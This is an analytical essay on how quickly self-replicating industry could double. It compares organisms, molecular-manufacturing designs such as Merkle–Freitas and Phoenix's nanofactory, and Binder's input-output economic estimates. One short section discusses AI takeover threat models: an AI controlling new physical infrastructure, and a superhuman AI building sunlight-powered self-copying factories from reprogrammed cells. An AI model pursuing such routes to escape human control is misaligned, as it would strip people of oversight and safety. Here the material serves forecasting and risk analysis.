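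One reader pointed out that a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make its successor's panels, which takes months or years with present technology. Another replied that no physical law requires it to take that long, since duckweed also has to collect the energy to make its leaves, and it doubles in a couple of days. Duckweed is a counterexample to the idea that every solar-powered replicator needs a year, but it doesn't show that silicon panels can collect the energy for their replacements as quickly, because leaves are made from different materials by a different process.

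### Growing small and building large

One reader proposed using large artificial animals called "biorobots". Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and metamorphosis turns a maggot's body into a fly's. Designers might therefore grow a huge mass of tiny organisms and then merge them into large biorobots that could build ordinary mines and factories.

Growing small organisms first and then turning them into biorobots is an ingenious way to avoid the link between size and slow growth. A kilogram of organisms that doubled every two days would become about 1,000 tonnes after 20 doublings, or 40 days. If turning them into biorobots then took six months, that delay would occur once instead of in every generation. However, the organisms would need several thousand tonnes of food, and whatever produced it would have to grow just as quickly.

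Davidson replied that metamorphosis changes the body of one organism, and he doubted that it could combine millions of organisms into one. He also noted that larger and more sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce. He said it was unclear whether designers could get around this, or how the creatures would take instructions and adapt to changing economic needs.

Davidson's point about size also affects his own estimate. If doubling time rises with the fourth root of mass, as it roughly does among animals, a 60-kilogram robot, 200 times heavier than a rat, would double in about five months, and a one-tonne machine in about ten and a half. Machines need not follow this trend, and Shulman's chickens show that plentiful food can weaken it even among animals. But someone who takes animals as a guide can't easily ignore the trend. On this evidence, doubling in days requires machines the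 size of insects, and machines of ordinary industrial size would take closer to a year.

Davidson and Hadshar do expect machines to shrink. In their account, robot factories eventually give way to molecular manufacturing.

### The same premise in arguments about AI takeover

Speed also matters to people who worry that AI systems might take control from humans. An AI system that relied on power stations and chip factories run by people would have a reason to keep those people alive and cooperative. Forethought notes that many routes to a takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner.

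If Anyone Builds It makes the boldest form of the biological argument, that a superhuman AI with a biology laboratory could build microscopic factories that run on sunlight and copy themselves. Algae already do this, and they can double in less than a day. Given the right genetic instructions, their ribosomes can also assemble a huge variety of proteins, which help to build other materials such as bone and wood. Its supplement therefore treats cells as general-purpose factories that an AI could reprogram or improve on.

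Davidson and Hadshar pass over organisms without brains because they want machines that can do complicated work. The supplement uses these organisms, relying on the instructions in their genes rather than on brains. If genetic instructions are enough, a doubling time of hours becomes relevant. But a ribosome makes only proteins, and going from proteins to power stations and computer chips is a much bigger step than going from proteins to bone. An AI would need both power stations and chips to manage without human industry.

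The doubling time greatly affects how much warning people would have. Shulman tells Patel that humanity uses less than a thousandth of the energy the Earth could support. An industry would need ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. That would take ten days if it doubled daily, about 14 months at the rat's rate, and ten years if it doubled yearly.

The same arithmetic applies to rival countries. Shulman gives 80,000 Hours the example of machinery that doubles 12 times in a year, growing 4,096-fold. If a country started a year later with the same technology, its rival could already have claimed most of the available resources in space. If machinery doubled only once a year, the same delay would leave the country with half as much of it as its rival.

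### What an existence proof adds to a forecast

The existence of fast-growing organisms should affect anyone's starting estimate, or prior, for how fast machines could grow. To see by how much, it helps to split the forecast into parts. The probability that machines double weekly by a given date is

P(possible) × P(designed by then, if possible) × P(built by then, if designed)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such machines are physically possible, a 20 per cent chance that engineers would design them by the date if they are possible, and a 50 per cent chance that somebody would then build them in time. Their forecast is then 5 per cent. An existence proof that made them certain that the machines are possible would raise it to 10 per cent. If they had already been 90 per cent sure of that, the proof would raise their forecast only from 9 to 10 per cent.

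Proof that something is possible can multiply its forecast probability by at most 1 / P(possible), unless it also makes the design look easier. Organisms may make the design look a little easier, because engineers can study and copy them. They also don't completely settle whether fast doubling is possible for the machines a forecaster cares about. Flies can double in days, but those machines would have to produce everything in an economy.

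The evidence is therefore most useful against the claim that fast growth is impossible. It is much less persuasive to someone who accepts that fast growth is possible but doubts that anyone will achieve it soon. Binder's work on industrial growth has met a similar response. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum thought Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

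Forecasters who reason from organisms can also mistake a possible speed for a likely one. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' interview suggests that, since some complex organisms replicate in days, a machine economy that copies itself every few months "could be a conservative estimate". This is reasonable if the aim is to stay well away from physical limits, but it depends on the organism chosen. If a forecaster took the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between a one-year doubling time and an organism's doubling time, the result would be about four weeks for fruit flies (which double in two days), four months for rats, and less than five days for cyanobacteria (which double in 1.5 hours).

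An existence proof also doesn't show when engineers will achieve the same thing. People had always seen from birds that objects heavier than air could fly, but powered aeroplanes arrived only in 1903. They soon flew faster than any bird, using engines and fixed wings instead of flapping. The example supports the view that engineers can overtake evolution, but also shows that they may take thousands of years to start.

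If Anyone Builds It discusses a more encouraging case. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman noted that DNA stores a bit of information in about 50 atoms, and estimated that engineers could one day store a bit in 100 atoms. Computer memory has since shrunk enormously, much as he expected. But the supplement's figures for a modern memory card imply that it stores about 6,000 times less information per unit of volume than Feynman estimated was possible. He was right to infer from biology that memory could shrink, but engineers still haven't reached his target after more than sixty years.

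The supplement treats how long self-replicating technology would take to invent as a separate question from whether it is possible. It bases its case for a short wait on the speed of AI research rather than on the algae, claiming that superhuman AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than people and would lose little of that advantage to slow experiments.

In Davidson and Hadshar's model, weekly doublings arrive about six years after automated industry first doubles in a year, but the model doesn't give a calendar date for that starting point. If it came in 2035, weekly doublings would arrive around 2041, and if it came in 2060, around 2066. The doubling times of flies and rats are equally consistent with both dates.

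## The case that molecular manufacturing could match or beat cells

Supporters of molecular manufacturing arrive at doubling times of hours by designing very small machines on paper and calculating how fast they would work, rather than by relying on how fast flies or rats reproduce. The engineer Eric Drexler started this line of work. He set out the physics in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and published his book *Nanosystems* a year later. Forethought treats such machines as the third and fastest stage of an industrial explosion, after human workers directed by AI and then automated robot factories.

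In these designs, a tool holds a reactive molecule against a chosen spot until it bonds there. Repeating this many times builds up diamond or a similarly stiff material made mostly of carbon. Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* calls the design method "exploratory engineering", in which designers rely on textbook physics and leave out anything poorly understood. The aim is to find out what a machine could do once it existed, leaving aside the problem of how to build the first one.

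### Why small machines can work faster

Suppose a machine of length L moves its parts at speed v. Carrying a part from one end of the machine to the other takes about

t = L / v

A one-metre robot arm moving at one metre per second needs a second for each trip. An arm a millionth of a metre long, moving at the same speed, needs a millionth of a second. If each trip carries a load equal to a fraction f of the machine's own mass, the time the machine takes to handle its own mass is

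T = L / (f v)

A machine a million times shorter therefore handles its own mass a million times faster.

One small arm weighs 10¹⁸ times less than the large one, so even with a million times as many trips it moves 10¹² times less material. The advantage appears only when 10¹⁸ small arms, which together weigh as much as the large one, all work at once.

Mass is proportional to L³, so T rises as the cube root of mass. Freitas and Merkle, following Hall, derive the same rule for a factory whose modules are scale models of one another. Among animals, doubling time rises as the fourth root of mass. If both became a thousand times heavier, the factory's doubling time would rise tenfold and the animal's 5.6-fold, so machines should gain more than animals from being small.

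The rule assumes that small machines can move as fast as large ones, and the strength of their parts does not prevent this. To bring a part of density ρ and size L up to speed v within a distance L, a machine must apply a force of about ρL³ × v²/L, or ρL²v². A table of Drexler's scaling laws from Union College shows that the force a part can withstand also grows as L², so the stress is about ρv² at every size. For diamond moving at one metre per second, this is a thirtieth of atmospheric pressure.

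Thermal motion is more of a problem for small machines. At temperature T, heat makes the tip of an arm jitter by a typical distance of

x = √(k_B T / s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. If the stiffness is 0.1 newtons per metre, the jitter is 0.2 nanometres, and the arm will often touch the wrong atom. An arm shrunk to a tenth of its length is ten times less stiff, so it jitters about three times as much. Drexler therefore made his arms short and thick, according to Freitas and Merkle.

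Friction may limit speed more than strength does. If drag is proportional to speed, v, and to the area of the rubbing surfaces, which scales as L² for a machine of length L, friction produces heat in proportion to v²L². The machine's volume scales as L³, so the heat per unit of volume scales as v²/L. At the same speed, a machine one-millionth as long would give off a million times as much heat per kilogram.

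Designers can reduce this heat by slowing the machines down. To keep heat per kilogram constant, speed must fall in proportion to the square root of length, so a machine a million times shorter handles its own mass only a thousand times faster. Drexler's machines are slow. Freitas and Merkle give figures in which parts travel about 10 nanometres a million times a second, or one centimetre per second.

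The rule also assumes that f is the same for machines of every size. A factory robot might lift a tenth of its own weight, but a machine of a billion atoms that adds one atom at a time carries only a billionth. The number of trips then matters far more than the time each trip takes.

### Machines that float in liquid

The simplest proposals are for assemblers, single machines that float in a liquid and build objects one small piece at a time. Pressure pulses in the liquid, ten million a second, supply both power and instructions.

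Freitas and Merkle describe the smallest of Drexler's designs, which has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. It performs around 200 operations a second, using about 50,000 pulses for each. If each operation adds one atom, placing 20 million atoms takes about 28 hours, so Drexler estimates that the machine could build something as complex as itself in about a day. But he gives no way to release a copy without disturbing the parent's sealed interior, so the design isn't yet a replicator.

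It also needs chemists to supply several kinds of custom molecule as feedstock, each with a "handle" of several dozen atoms for the machine to grip. The discarded handles would take up more space than the product. The one-day figure therefore leaves out much of the work of making a copy, which would happen in a chemical plant.

Merkle's design from 1998–2000 has a billion atoms. Freitas and Merkle assume 1,000 pulses per atom, so one copy takes 10¹² pulses, or 28 hours again. The parent builds two copies inside its own casing and then bursts, so at this rate the population would double every 56 hours.

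The two later worked together on the Merkle–Freitas assembler, which has the most detailed design of the three. Freitas and Merkle count 203,908,873 atoms in it, about nine-tenths of them in a plain diamond hull. It would take in acetylene, a simple gas of carbon and hydrogen, dissolved in liquid octane. Nearly all of each copy would be made from the acetylene, but the tool tips would also need 30 silicon atoms and 30 tin atoms, supplied by a dozen "vitamin" molecules.

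Freitas and Merkle estimate that this assembler would copy itself in a million seconds, or about 12 days. It places about 200 atoms a second, using about 49,000 pulses per atom. Because it needs so many pulses per atom, it takes ten times as long to copy itself as Merkle's earlier design, even though it has only a fifth as many atoms.

A bacterium weighs about 250 times as much as this assembler, yet *E. coli* in broth could double more than 800 times in those 12 days. The bacterium is faster because it works with larger pieces and has far more machinery to join them. Each ribosome joins about 20 amino acids (roughly 300 atoms) a second, and a fast-growing cell has tens of thousands of ribosomes. The assembler has a single pair of arms that handle a few atoms at a time.

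Freitas and Merkle admit that their assembler would replicate at least a thousand times more slowly than organisms of its size. The trend line they fit to 126 species gives a replication time of about 13 minutes for an organism that light. They made the design as simple as possible because people would have to build the first assembler without the help of another. They think later machines could probably be 10 to 100 times more efficient than organisms of the same size, although the machines would use more power per kilogram.

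Freitas and Merkle's figure of 1,000 seconds for a copy applies to these later machines. At that speed, capacity would double 20 times, growing a millionfold, in 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. A replicating machine shop that copied itself in months would need between 2 and 20 years for the same growth. Its owners would have to pay skilled operators throughout and might end up with obsolete equipment, so Freitas and Merkle think that only microscopic replicators make commercial sense. None of the designs described here achieves a copy time of 1,000 seconds, though the commercial argument is a good reason to want one.

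### Factories that fit on a desk

A single assembler is too slow to make anything large. Phoenix (2003) calculates in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a machine adding a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to make a gram. To solve this problem, Drexler proposed a factory full of tiny machines that make small blocks and join them into larger ones in stages.

Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's proposed desktop factory would weigh about a kilogram and make a one-kilogram product every hour. Its feedstock would be a solution of small organic molecules. Most of the chemistry would happen in molecular mills, where moving belts carry parts past fixed stations that each repeat one operation. If the factory could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

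It isn't clear whether a set of mills could copy itself. Phoenix points out that because each station does only one job, a factory that made all the parts of all its stations might need a very large number of stations, and nobody had worked out how many. The specialisation that makes the mills fast may also make a self-copying set hard to design.

Phoenix, then director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, replaced the mills with programmable fabricators. Each fabricator is a cube about 200 nanometres across that builds one block of its own size. The factory combines the blocks in 19 stages, doubling their length each time, to make a four-kilogram product about ten centimetres wide.

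A production run takes as long as a fabricator needs to build one block, and Phoenix bases that time on Merkle's 28-hour assembler. Merkle had calculated that its mechanism could run ten times faster if it didn't have to wait for pressure pulses to travel through liquid, which would cut the time to about three hours. Phoenix calls the three-hour figure "plausible, though not defensible". Merkle also told him that a hundredfold increase in the original frequency might work, which would cut a run to about 15 minutes, but Phoenix thought this might be too aggressive.

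The factory would weigh 9.4 kilograms, including computers, walls, cranes and thousands of spare fabricators in every module. Each run yields four kilograms, and radiation damage adds an extra run, so a copy takes three or four runs, or 9 to 12 hours. Growing the first factory from a single fabricator would take 250–300 runs, which Phoenix estimates at about 40 days if every intermediate design works the first time.

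| Design | Size | Feedstock | Does it copy itself? | Projected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's smallest assembler | 20 million atoms | Custom molecules with handles | Builds something as complex as itself, but can't release it | About a day |
| Merkle's assembler | 1 billion atoms | Molecules in solution | Yes, but the parent is lost | 28 hours a copy, 56 hours to double |
| Merkle–Freitas assembler | 204 million atoms | Acetylene, with a little silicon and tin | Yes | About 12 days |
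| Drexler's desktop factory | About 1 kg | Small organic molecules | Only if it can make all its own parts | About an hour |
| Phoenix's nanofactory | 9.4 kg | Molecules in solution | Yes, if the fabricators work | 9–12 hours |

None of these times beats *E. coli* in broth, but Drexler's factory would come close despite weighing a kilogram. Because the factory consists of densely packed microscopic machines, a kilogram of bacteria is a better comparison than a one-kilogram animal. The bacteria can also double in under an hour if every cell gets enough food and oxygen. From the rat and the fourth-root trend, we would expect the animal to take about eight weeks, over a thousand times longer than the factory.

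Phoenix's factory would need similar support. He allows 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, although he says nobody can reliably estimate the friction without a detailed fabricator design. A factory producing four kilograms in three hours would give off about 200 kilowatts of heat, or 20 kilowatts per kilogram of factory, which is more than ten thousand times the figure for a human body. He proposes pumping a slurry of tiny ice capsules through the factory at nearly two litres a second to remove the heat. If each run took 15 minutes, the heat would rise to more than two megawatts, even if faster movement caused no extra friction.

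Making one 9.4-kilogram copy would use about 1,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in six weeks. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists electric power and a means of cooling among the inputs a nanofactory needs, along with natural gas, propane or acetylene. If the number of factories doubled twice a day, the supply of all these would have to grow at the same rate.

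### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of these designs was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He published his main objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that when two atoms bond, perhaps a dozen others nearby shift as well, so a machine would have to control them all. Its fingers would themselves be made of atoms, and that many fingers wouldn't fit in a space about a nanometre across, which he called the "fat fingers" problem. He also thought that atoms would often stay bonded to the finger that carried them, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

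Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and several colleagues replied that no assembler needs a finger for every atom. One tool tip brings in the reactive molecule, while existing bonds hold the atoms around the site roughly in place. Designers would keep the molecule from sticking to the tip by choosing a tip that binds it more weakly than the workpiece will. The group also pointed out that ribosomes and enzymes join chosen molecules in chosen places without fingers.

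Smalley and Drexler continued the argument in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003. Smalley accepted the example of the ribosome but noted that ribosomes and enzymes work in water. He argued that machines like them could make flesh or wood, but not steel or computer chips. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would work dry. Smalley thought this made precise chemistry impossible, because two molecules that a machine simply pushes together would usually react in the wrong way or not at all.

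The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can join selected parts in a set order, millions of times, at a useful speed. This proves only part of Drexler's claim, because ribosomes make only proteins and no known organism builds anything out of diamond. The reply about tool tips is more relevant, because chemists can test it one reaction at a time. If a tip reliably released the right atoms in the right places, Smalley would be wrong about that reaction, though perhaps still right about others.

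Freitas and Merkle open one of their appendices with Smalley's 2001 statement that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". Below it they print his remark from a year earlier that scientists who say something is impossible are "probably wrong".

### Thermal motion, surfaces and the 2006 review

The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), is less categorical. He accepts that nanoscale machines are possible, since cells are full of them, but thinks Drexler chose the wrong kind. In water at room temperature, molecules constantly knock small objects about, and surfaces that come close together tend to stick. Cells use both effects. Proteins fold into shape because random motion lets them try many arrangements, and their sticky patches hold the right one together. Designers who copy the rigid gears and bearings of large machines have to work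 against both effects.

Supporters reply that their machines would work in a vacuum or an inert gas, with arms stiff enough to limit the jitter. On friction and sticking, Freitas and Merkle cite Richard Feynman's 1959 suggestion that tiny bearings could run without lubricant, and Drexler's 1987 analysis of how the symmetry of a bearing's surfaces affects its motion. If the bumps on the two surfaces have different spacings, they can't all lock together. In 2004, a Dutch group found a similar effect in graphite. Friction on a small flake almost vanished when they turned it so that its atoms were out of line with those beneath. This supports the physics of the bearings, although a graphite flake is far simpler than a gearbox.

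Jones has also asked how a machine could let in feedstock while keeping out everything else. The Merkle–Freitas design does this with a sealed drawer that carries up to four acetylene molecules through the wall at a time. Jones also doubts that small pieces of diamond would keep their designed shape, because surface atoms often rearrange themselves to use up spare bonds. To prevent this, Freitas and Merkle cover every exposed surface of their finished assembler with hydrogen. This answers the objection less completely for a half-built part, because the machine has to leave some spots bare while it adds atoms to them.

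*A Matter of Size*, the US National Academies' 2006 review of federal nanotechnology research, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems might reach. The review committee didn't call the technology impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to real devices. The lack of reliable speed predictions is a serious problem for using these designs to forecast doubling times.

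Supporters compare the lack of hardware to the early history of computers. *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, a 1990s article in MIT Technology Review, made this comparison and put molecular-manufacturing products "a few decades away". Engineers knew about electrical relays in the 1820s and about stored programs soon after, but built relay computers only much later, when they had a good theory of computation. Molecular manufacturing is in nearly the opposite position, since it has decades of theory but no machine.

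### What laboratories can do

By 2026 nobody had built any of the machines in the table. But researchers can place single atoms with scanning probe microscopes, which move a very sharp tip across a surface. At IBM in 1989, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on cold nickel. This took 22 hours, or about 38 minutes per atom.

An experiment in Osaka in 2003 was closer to what Drexler has in mind. Using only mechanical force, the researchers pressed a tip against a cold silicon surface, pulled out a chosen atom, and later put another in the gap. Silicon atoms bond strongly to their neighbours, whereas xenon atoms only rest on nickel. The experiment therefore answers the broadest version of the sticky-fingers objection, at least for silicon. It doesn't show that a tip could build a three-dimensional part out of carbon.

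Automation has made atom placement faster. In 2016 a group in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by sliding chlorine atoms across copper. They needed roughly ten minutes to write 64 bits, or about one atom every ten seconds.

To copy itself in one day, the Merkle–Freitas assembler would have to place about 2,400 atoms a second, roughly 24,000 times the Delft rate. Drexler's smallest design would need to place 230 a second, about 2,300 times that rate. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology uses a round figure of ten automated operations a second for a scanning probe microscope. Even if each operation placed an atom, the microscope would be 240 times too slow for the first design and 23 times too slow for the second.

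A microscope that closed this gap would still be far too slow to replicate itself in a day, because it is so much heavier than an assembler. The same illustration gives it a mass of two kilograms, or about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms if it is mostly steel. At ten atoms a second, it would take nearly 70 million billion years to place that many atoms.

Machines made of DNA avoid this problem, because chemists can produce billions of them in a drop. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built a DNA assembly line, in which a walker moved past three stations and could pick up a gold particle at each. The group could make eight different products by setting each station to load or hold back its particle. In 2018 a team in Munich used electric fields to swing a 25-nanometre DNA arm between positions within milliseconds, about 100,000 times faster than earlier DNA machines, which relied on new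 strands drifting into place.

DNA arms are too floppy to force carbon atoms into a diamond. The gold particles in Seeman's experiment each contained thousands of atoms that chemists had already put together, and the chemists had to make the DNA strands for every new machine.

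## The case for about a year, from industrial accounts

Governments publish figures on how much steel, electricity and other inputs each industry uses. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates the growth of automated industry from these figures instead of from organisms. In his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that AI and robots can do all the work people do now, but that production methods otherwise stay the same. He then calculates how quickly industry could build a second copy of itself.

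### Finding the fastest balanced growth

The figures come from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. As Binder explains, the US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years on what they buy and from whom, and government statisticians add up the answers by industry. An entry might show the value of the aluminium in each dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. The tables take years to compile, so the newest set is for 2017.

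Von Neumann's method finds the fastest growth that these quantities allow. Suppose an economy makes only machines and generators, and neither ever wears out. A plant that turns out 10 machines a year needs 5 machines and 10 generators to run. A plant that turns out 10 generators a year needs 2 machines and 6 generators. If the economy makes m machines and n generators a year, it must own 0.5m + 0.2n machines and m + 0.6n generators. For both stocks to grow at the same rate g,

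m = g(0.5m + 0.2n)

n = g(m + 0.6n)

The only solution with both m and n positive is g = 1 per year and n = 2.5m. There are then 2.5 generators for every machine, and both stocks double every 8.3 months.

An economy that starts with a different mix has to correct it first. If it had ten machines and ten generators, at least five of the machines would stand idle for lack of power. The United States is in a similar position, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for the fastest growth. When Binder modelled the change, electricity generation took about four years to double and another two to double again.

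Improving one part of the economy has a limited effect on the doubling time. In the example, halving any one of the four requirements shortens it by at most a seventh, to 7.1 months.

Real industries also use up materials and wear out their equipment. If x is the list of every industry's yearly output, the full equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the goods and services it uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment and buildings it must own. The output that remains after subtracting Ax and Dx goes into growth. The US tables cover 402 industries, and Binder solves the equation for the 398 that the tables also list as products.

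### What the US accounts give

The table converts the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* into doubling times in months. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Today's operating hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 15 | 11 | 7 |
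| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to start work | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks an automated economy would fall between the last two columns, because robots could repair machines and change tools faster than people do, but cutting tools would still wear out and equipment would still have to cool.

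Replacing the workers adds only about a month to the doubling time. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot running nearly all year does the work of about four people, and that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking of about 130. He later wrote that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but his own figures show a larger effect. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers takes ten times as much computing, the doubling time with round-the-clock factories rises from about 11 months to 18. An economy doubling every 18 months would still grow far faster than any does today.

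Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up, because a half-finished factory ties up machines and materials that could have been used to produce more of both. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. On average, materials sit idle for about half the construction time, since builders install some of them only near the end. Binder's table allows an average of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

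Consumption makes the largest difference. The bottom row uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against more of it later. Binder's 20-month figure comes from the simpler assumption that the economy reinvests half its output. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked why growth wouldn't stop at the rate at which people want more things, and who would be "buying a car every other day". Others replied that an arms race has no natural limit. Binder also expects rivalry to keep reinvestment high. If two countries start with equal output and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, one that does so will produce more than twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half.

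### Whether dollars can stand in for tonnes

Input-output tables are in dollars, while machines need tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity. Measuring in dollars doesn't necessarily distort the growth rate. In the economy of machines and generators, the growth rate is the same whether a generator costs as much as a machine or ten times as much, because growth depends only on how many machines and generators it takes to make more of them.

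Errors arise when an industry's dollar figures combine many different products or don't correspond to any product. In Binder's calculations for 18 countries, Ireland's doubling time appears to be about seven months because multinational companies book profits there that they earn elsewhere, which inflates Irish output relative to the country's factories. Binder excludes Ireland, and the United Kingdom because of a problem with its capital figures. Doubling times for the other 16 countries range from about 12 months for France to 21 for Germany, assuming free labour and today's operating hours.

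Those calculations use only 45 broad industries. For the United States, they give a growth rate of 0.54 a year, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables, so averaging unlike products together doesn't seem to change the result much at this level. Averaging could still hide differences within the 398 industries.

Leontief's early results are also encouraging. In 1945 he used his tables to project US steel needs for 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting an economy much like the one he had measured. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and nobody has tested the tables on a change that large.

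### Simpler calculations that also give a year

Davidson and Hadshar used much rougher methods to reach Forethought's figure of about a year for the first doubling. One was to compare the value of US manufacturing's fixed assets (machinery and buildings) with what the sector produces in a year.

They give the value of those assets in 2022 as $5.4 billion, which must be a slip for $5.4 trillion. American businesses already owned fixed assets worth $127 billion in 1925, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025), and the bureau's data in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* put hotels and other accommodation alone at $579 billion in 2022. A figure of $5.4 trillion is also plausible because it would give manufacturing about a fifth of the roughly $27 trillion of private equipment and structures in Binder's accounts. If output is in the same wrong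 unit, the slip doesn't affect the doubling time, which depends only on the ratio of assets to output.

Dividing assets by output treats everything factories make as though it could be used to build more factories, although much of it is food, cars and medicine. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that would have to grow too. Binder's method deals with both problems and gives a similar answer, which lends the estimate some support. But the two estimates aren't fully independent, because both start from how much American industry produces with its existing equipment.

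An engineer who commented on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* started from a single workshop instead. He estimated that a machine shop with human staff could duplicate its own equipment in about a year. He cut this to about five weeks by assuming that the shop ran around the clock, built less durable tools and made everything a fifth of its normal size. The smaller size gave the largest gain, because he reasoned that most industrial processes run five times faster at that scale. He named ovens, the spread of heat and electric motors as exceptions.

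### What happens if production methods change

Binder's one-year figure assumes that robots would work in factories designed for people, using methods that made sense when labour was expensive. The 2017 tables include, for example, a mining company's spending on lunch for its miners and offices for its managers. Removing this kind of spending raises his maximum growth rate with round-the-clock factories to 1.15 a year, a doubling time of about seven months. Adding construction delays, at the fastest speeds anyone has achieved, lowers the rate to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of a little over nine months.

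Equipment could also be less durable. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, it is often worth paying for a machine that lasts 30 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold in that time, so the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of those years. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would allow faster growth, although Binder is unsure how much cheaper engineers could make them.

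Old production methods may help for a related reason. For seventy years American manufacturers have saved labour by adding equipment, which raises output per worker but leaves more machinery to copy. Binder finds that the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017 if labour had been free. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment might therefore suit a robot economy better than one with five workers and far more machinery. He could compare only 97 of the 398 industries with older versions, because others, such as accounting and computers, have changed too much.

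Combining these changes, Binder puts the maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means a doubling time of four to eight months. People have used each of these methods, but no economy has combined them.

Delays become a stronger limit at these speeds. In a simple economy that would grow at rate r without delays, a wait of τ years before new capital starts work reduces growth to the g that satisfies

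g = r e^(−gτ)

With a six-month wait, an economy that would otherwise grow at a rate of 1 per year grows at 0.70 per year and doubles in about 12 months. If its equipment became ten times as productive, it would double in 3.1 months. Without the wait, the same improvement would cut the doubling time to 25 days.

### Running short of oil

The seven-month figure also depends on fossil fuels. Binder estimates that the world has extracted 1.57 trillion barrels of oil and could recover another 1.5 trillion. Building a second copy of today's capital stock would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel burned during construction, so the recoverable oil is enough for one doubling but not for growth to five times today's size. Gas and coal would last much longer, and chemists can turn either into liquid fuel, but burning that much would severely damage the climate.

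Metals are less of an obstacle. The copper content of ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today, and mining enough to double the capital stock would take about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

If industry ran on electricity from today's solar panels, Binder's maximum growth rate would drop from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of about 17 months. Power generation would become the slowest industry to reproduce. It would need 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own inputs, so it couldn't grow faster than 1/1.6, or about 0.64 a year, regardless of what other industries did.

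Storing solar power for the night slows growth. At projected 2030 costs, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that adding four hours of batteries to a solar-powered economy lowers its growth rate from 0.68 to 0.45 a year. A reader objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

### How fast energy supply alone could double

Binder then drops the restriction to existing methods, though he excludes molecular manufacturing, and asks how fast a power system could reproduce if engineers designed it for that purpose. Today's solar panels contain a lot of material that helps them survive outdoors for 25 years. His panels would be thin films that robots roll out on the ground and replace after a year. The design also includes cables, converters and iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust.

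If the system stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres, it repays the energy in its own parts in 10.4 days. The factories that make those parts take energy to build too. In a slow economy each factory works for decades, so its share of the energy cost of any one panel is tiny. In an economy growing at rate g, the average factory is only 1/g old and has made far fewer panels. For this design, the total payback time in days comes to 10.4 + 154g, with g measured per day. The fastest growth is one over the payback time, so

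g(10.4 + 154g) = 1

This gives g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

Three other designs, with shorter cables or no batteries, take from 9 to 23 days. Transport between factories adds time, but each of the four designs still has a total between roughly ten days and a month. These times are a lower bound on the economy's doubling time with power systems of this kind, not a forecast, because the rest of the economy would have to grow as fast to match them.

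The estimates of factory size are uncertain. Binder had Claude, an AI model, work out the lightest plant for each of 36 processes and how long it would take to build. He compared the ten most important with today's industries. Relative to the energy passing through them, he found that most needed one to six times less energy to build, but the delivery vehicles needed 19 times less. When he used today's capital requirements instead, the doubling time before delays rose from 13 days to 32. His result therefore doesn't depend on the factories being unusually light, but it does depend on the new solar films lasting a year outdoors.

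Binder sets aside fast-growing algae and cyanobacteria because they can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or carry energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power a real economy. This is a good reason not to use their doubling time for a power grid. It is a weaker reason to rule out living things elsewhere in the supply chain, such as crops grown to fuel power stations, though the number of power stations would also have to grow.

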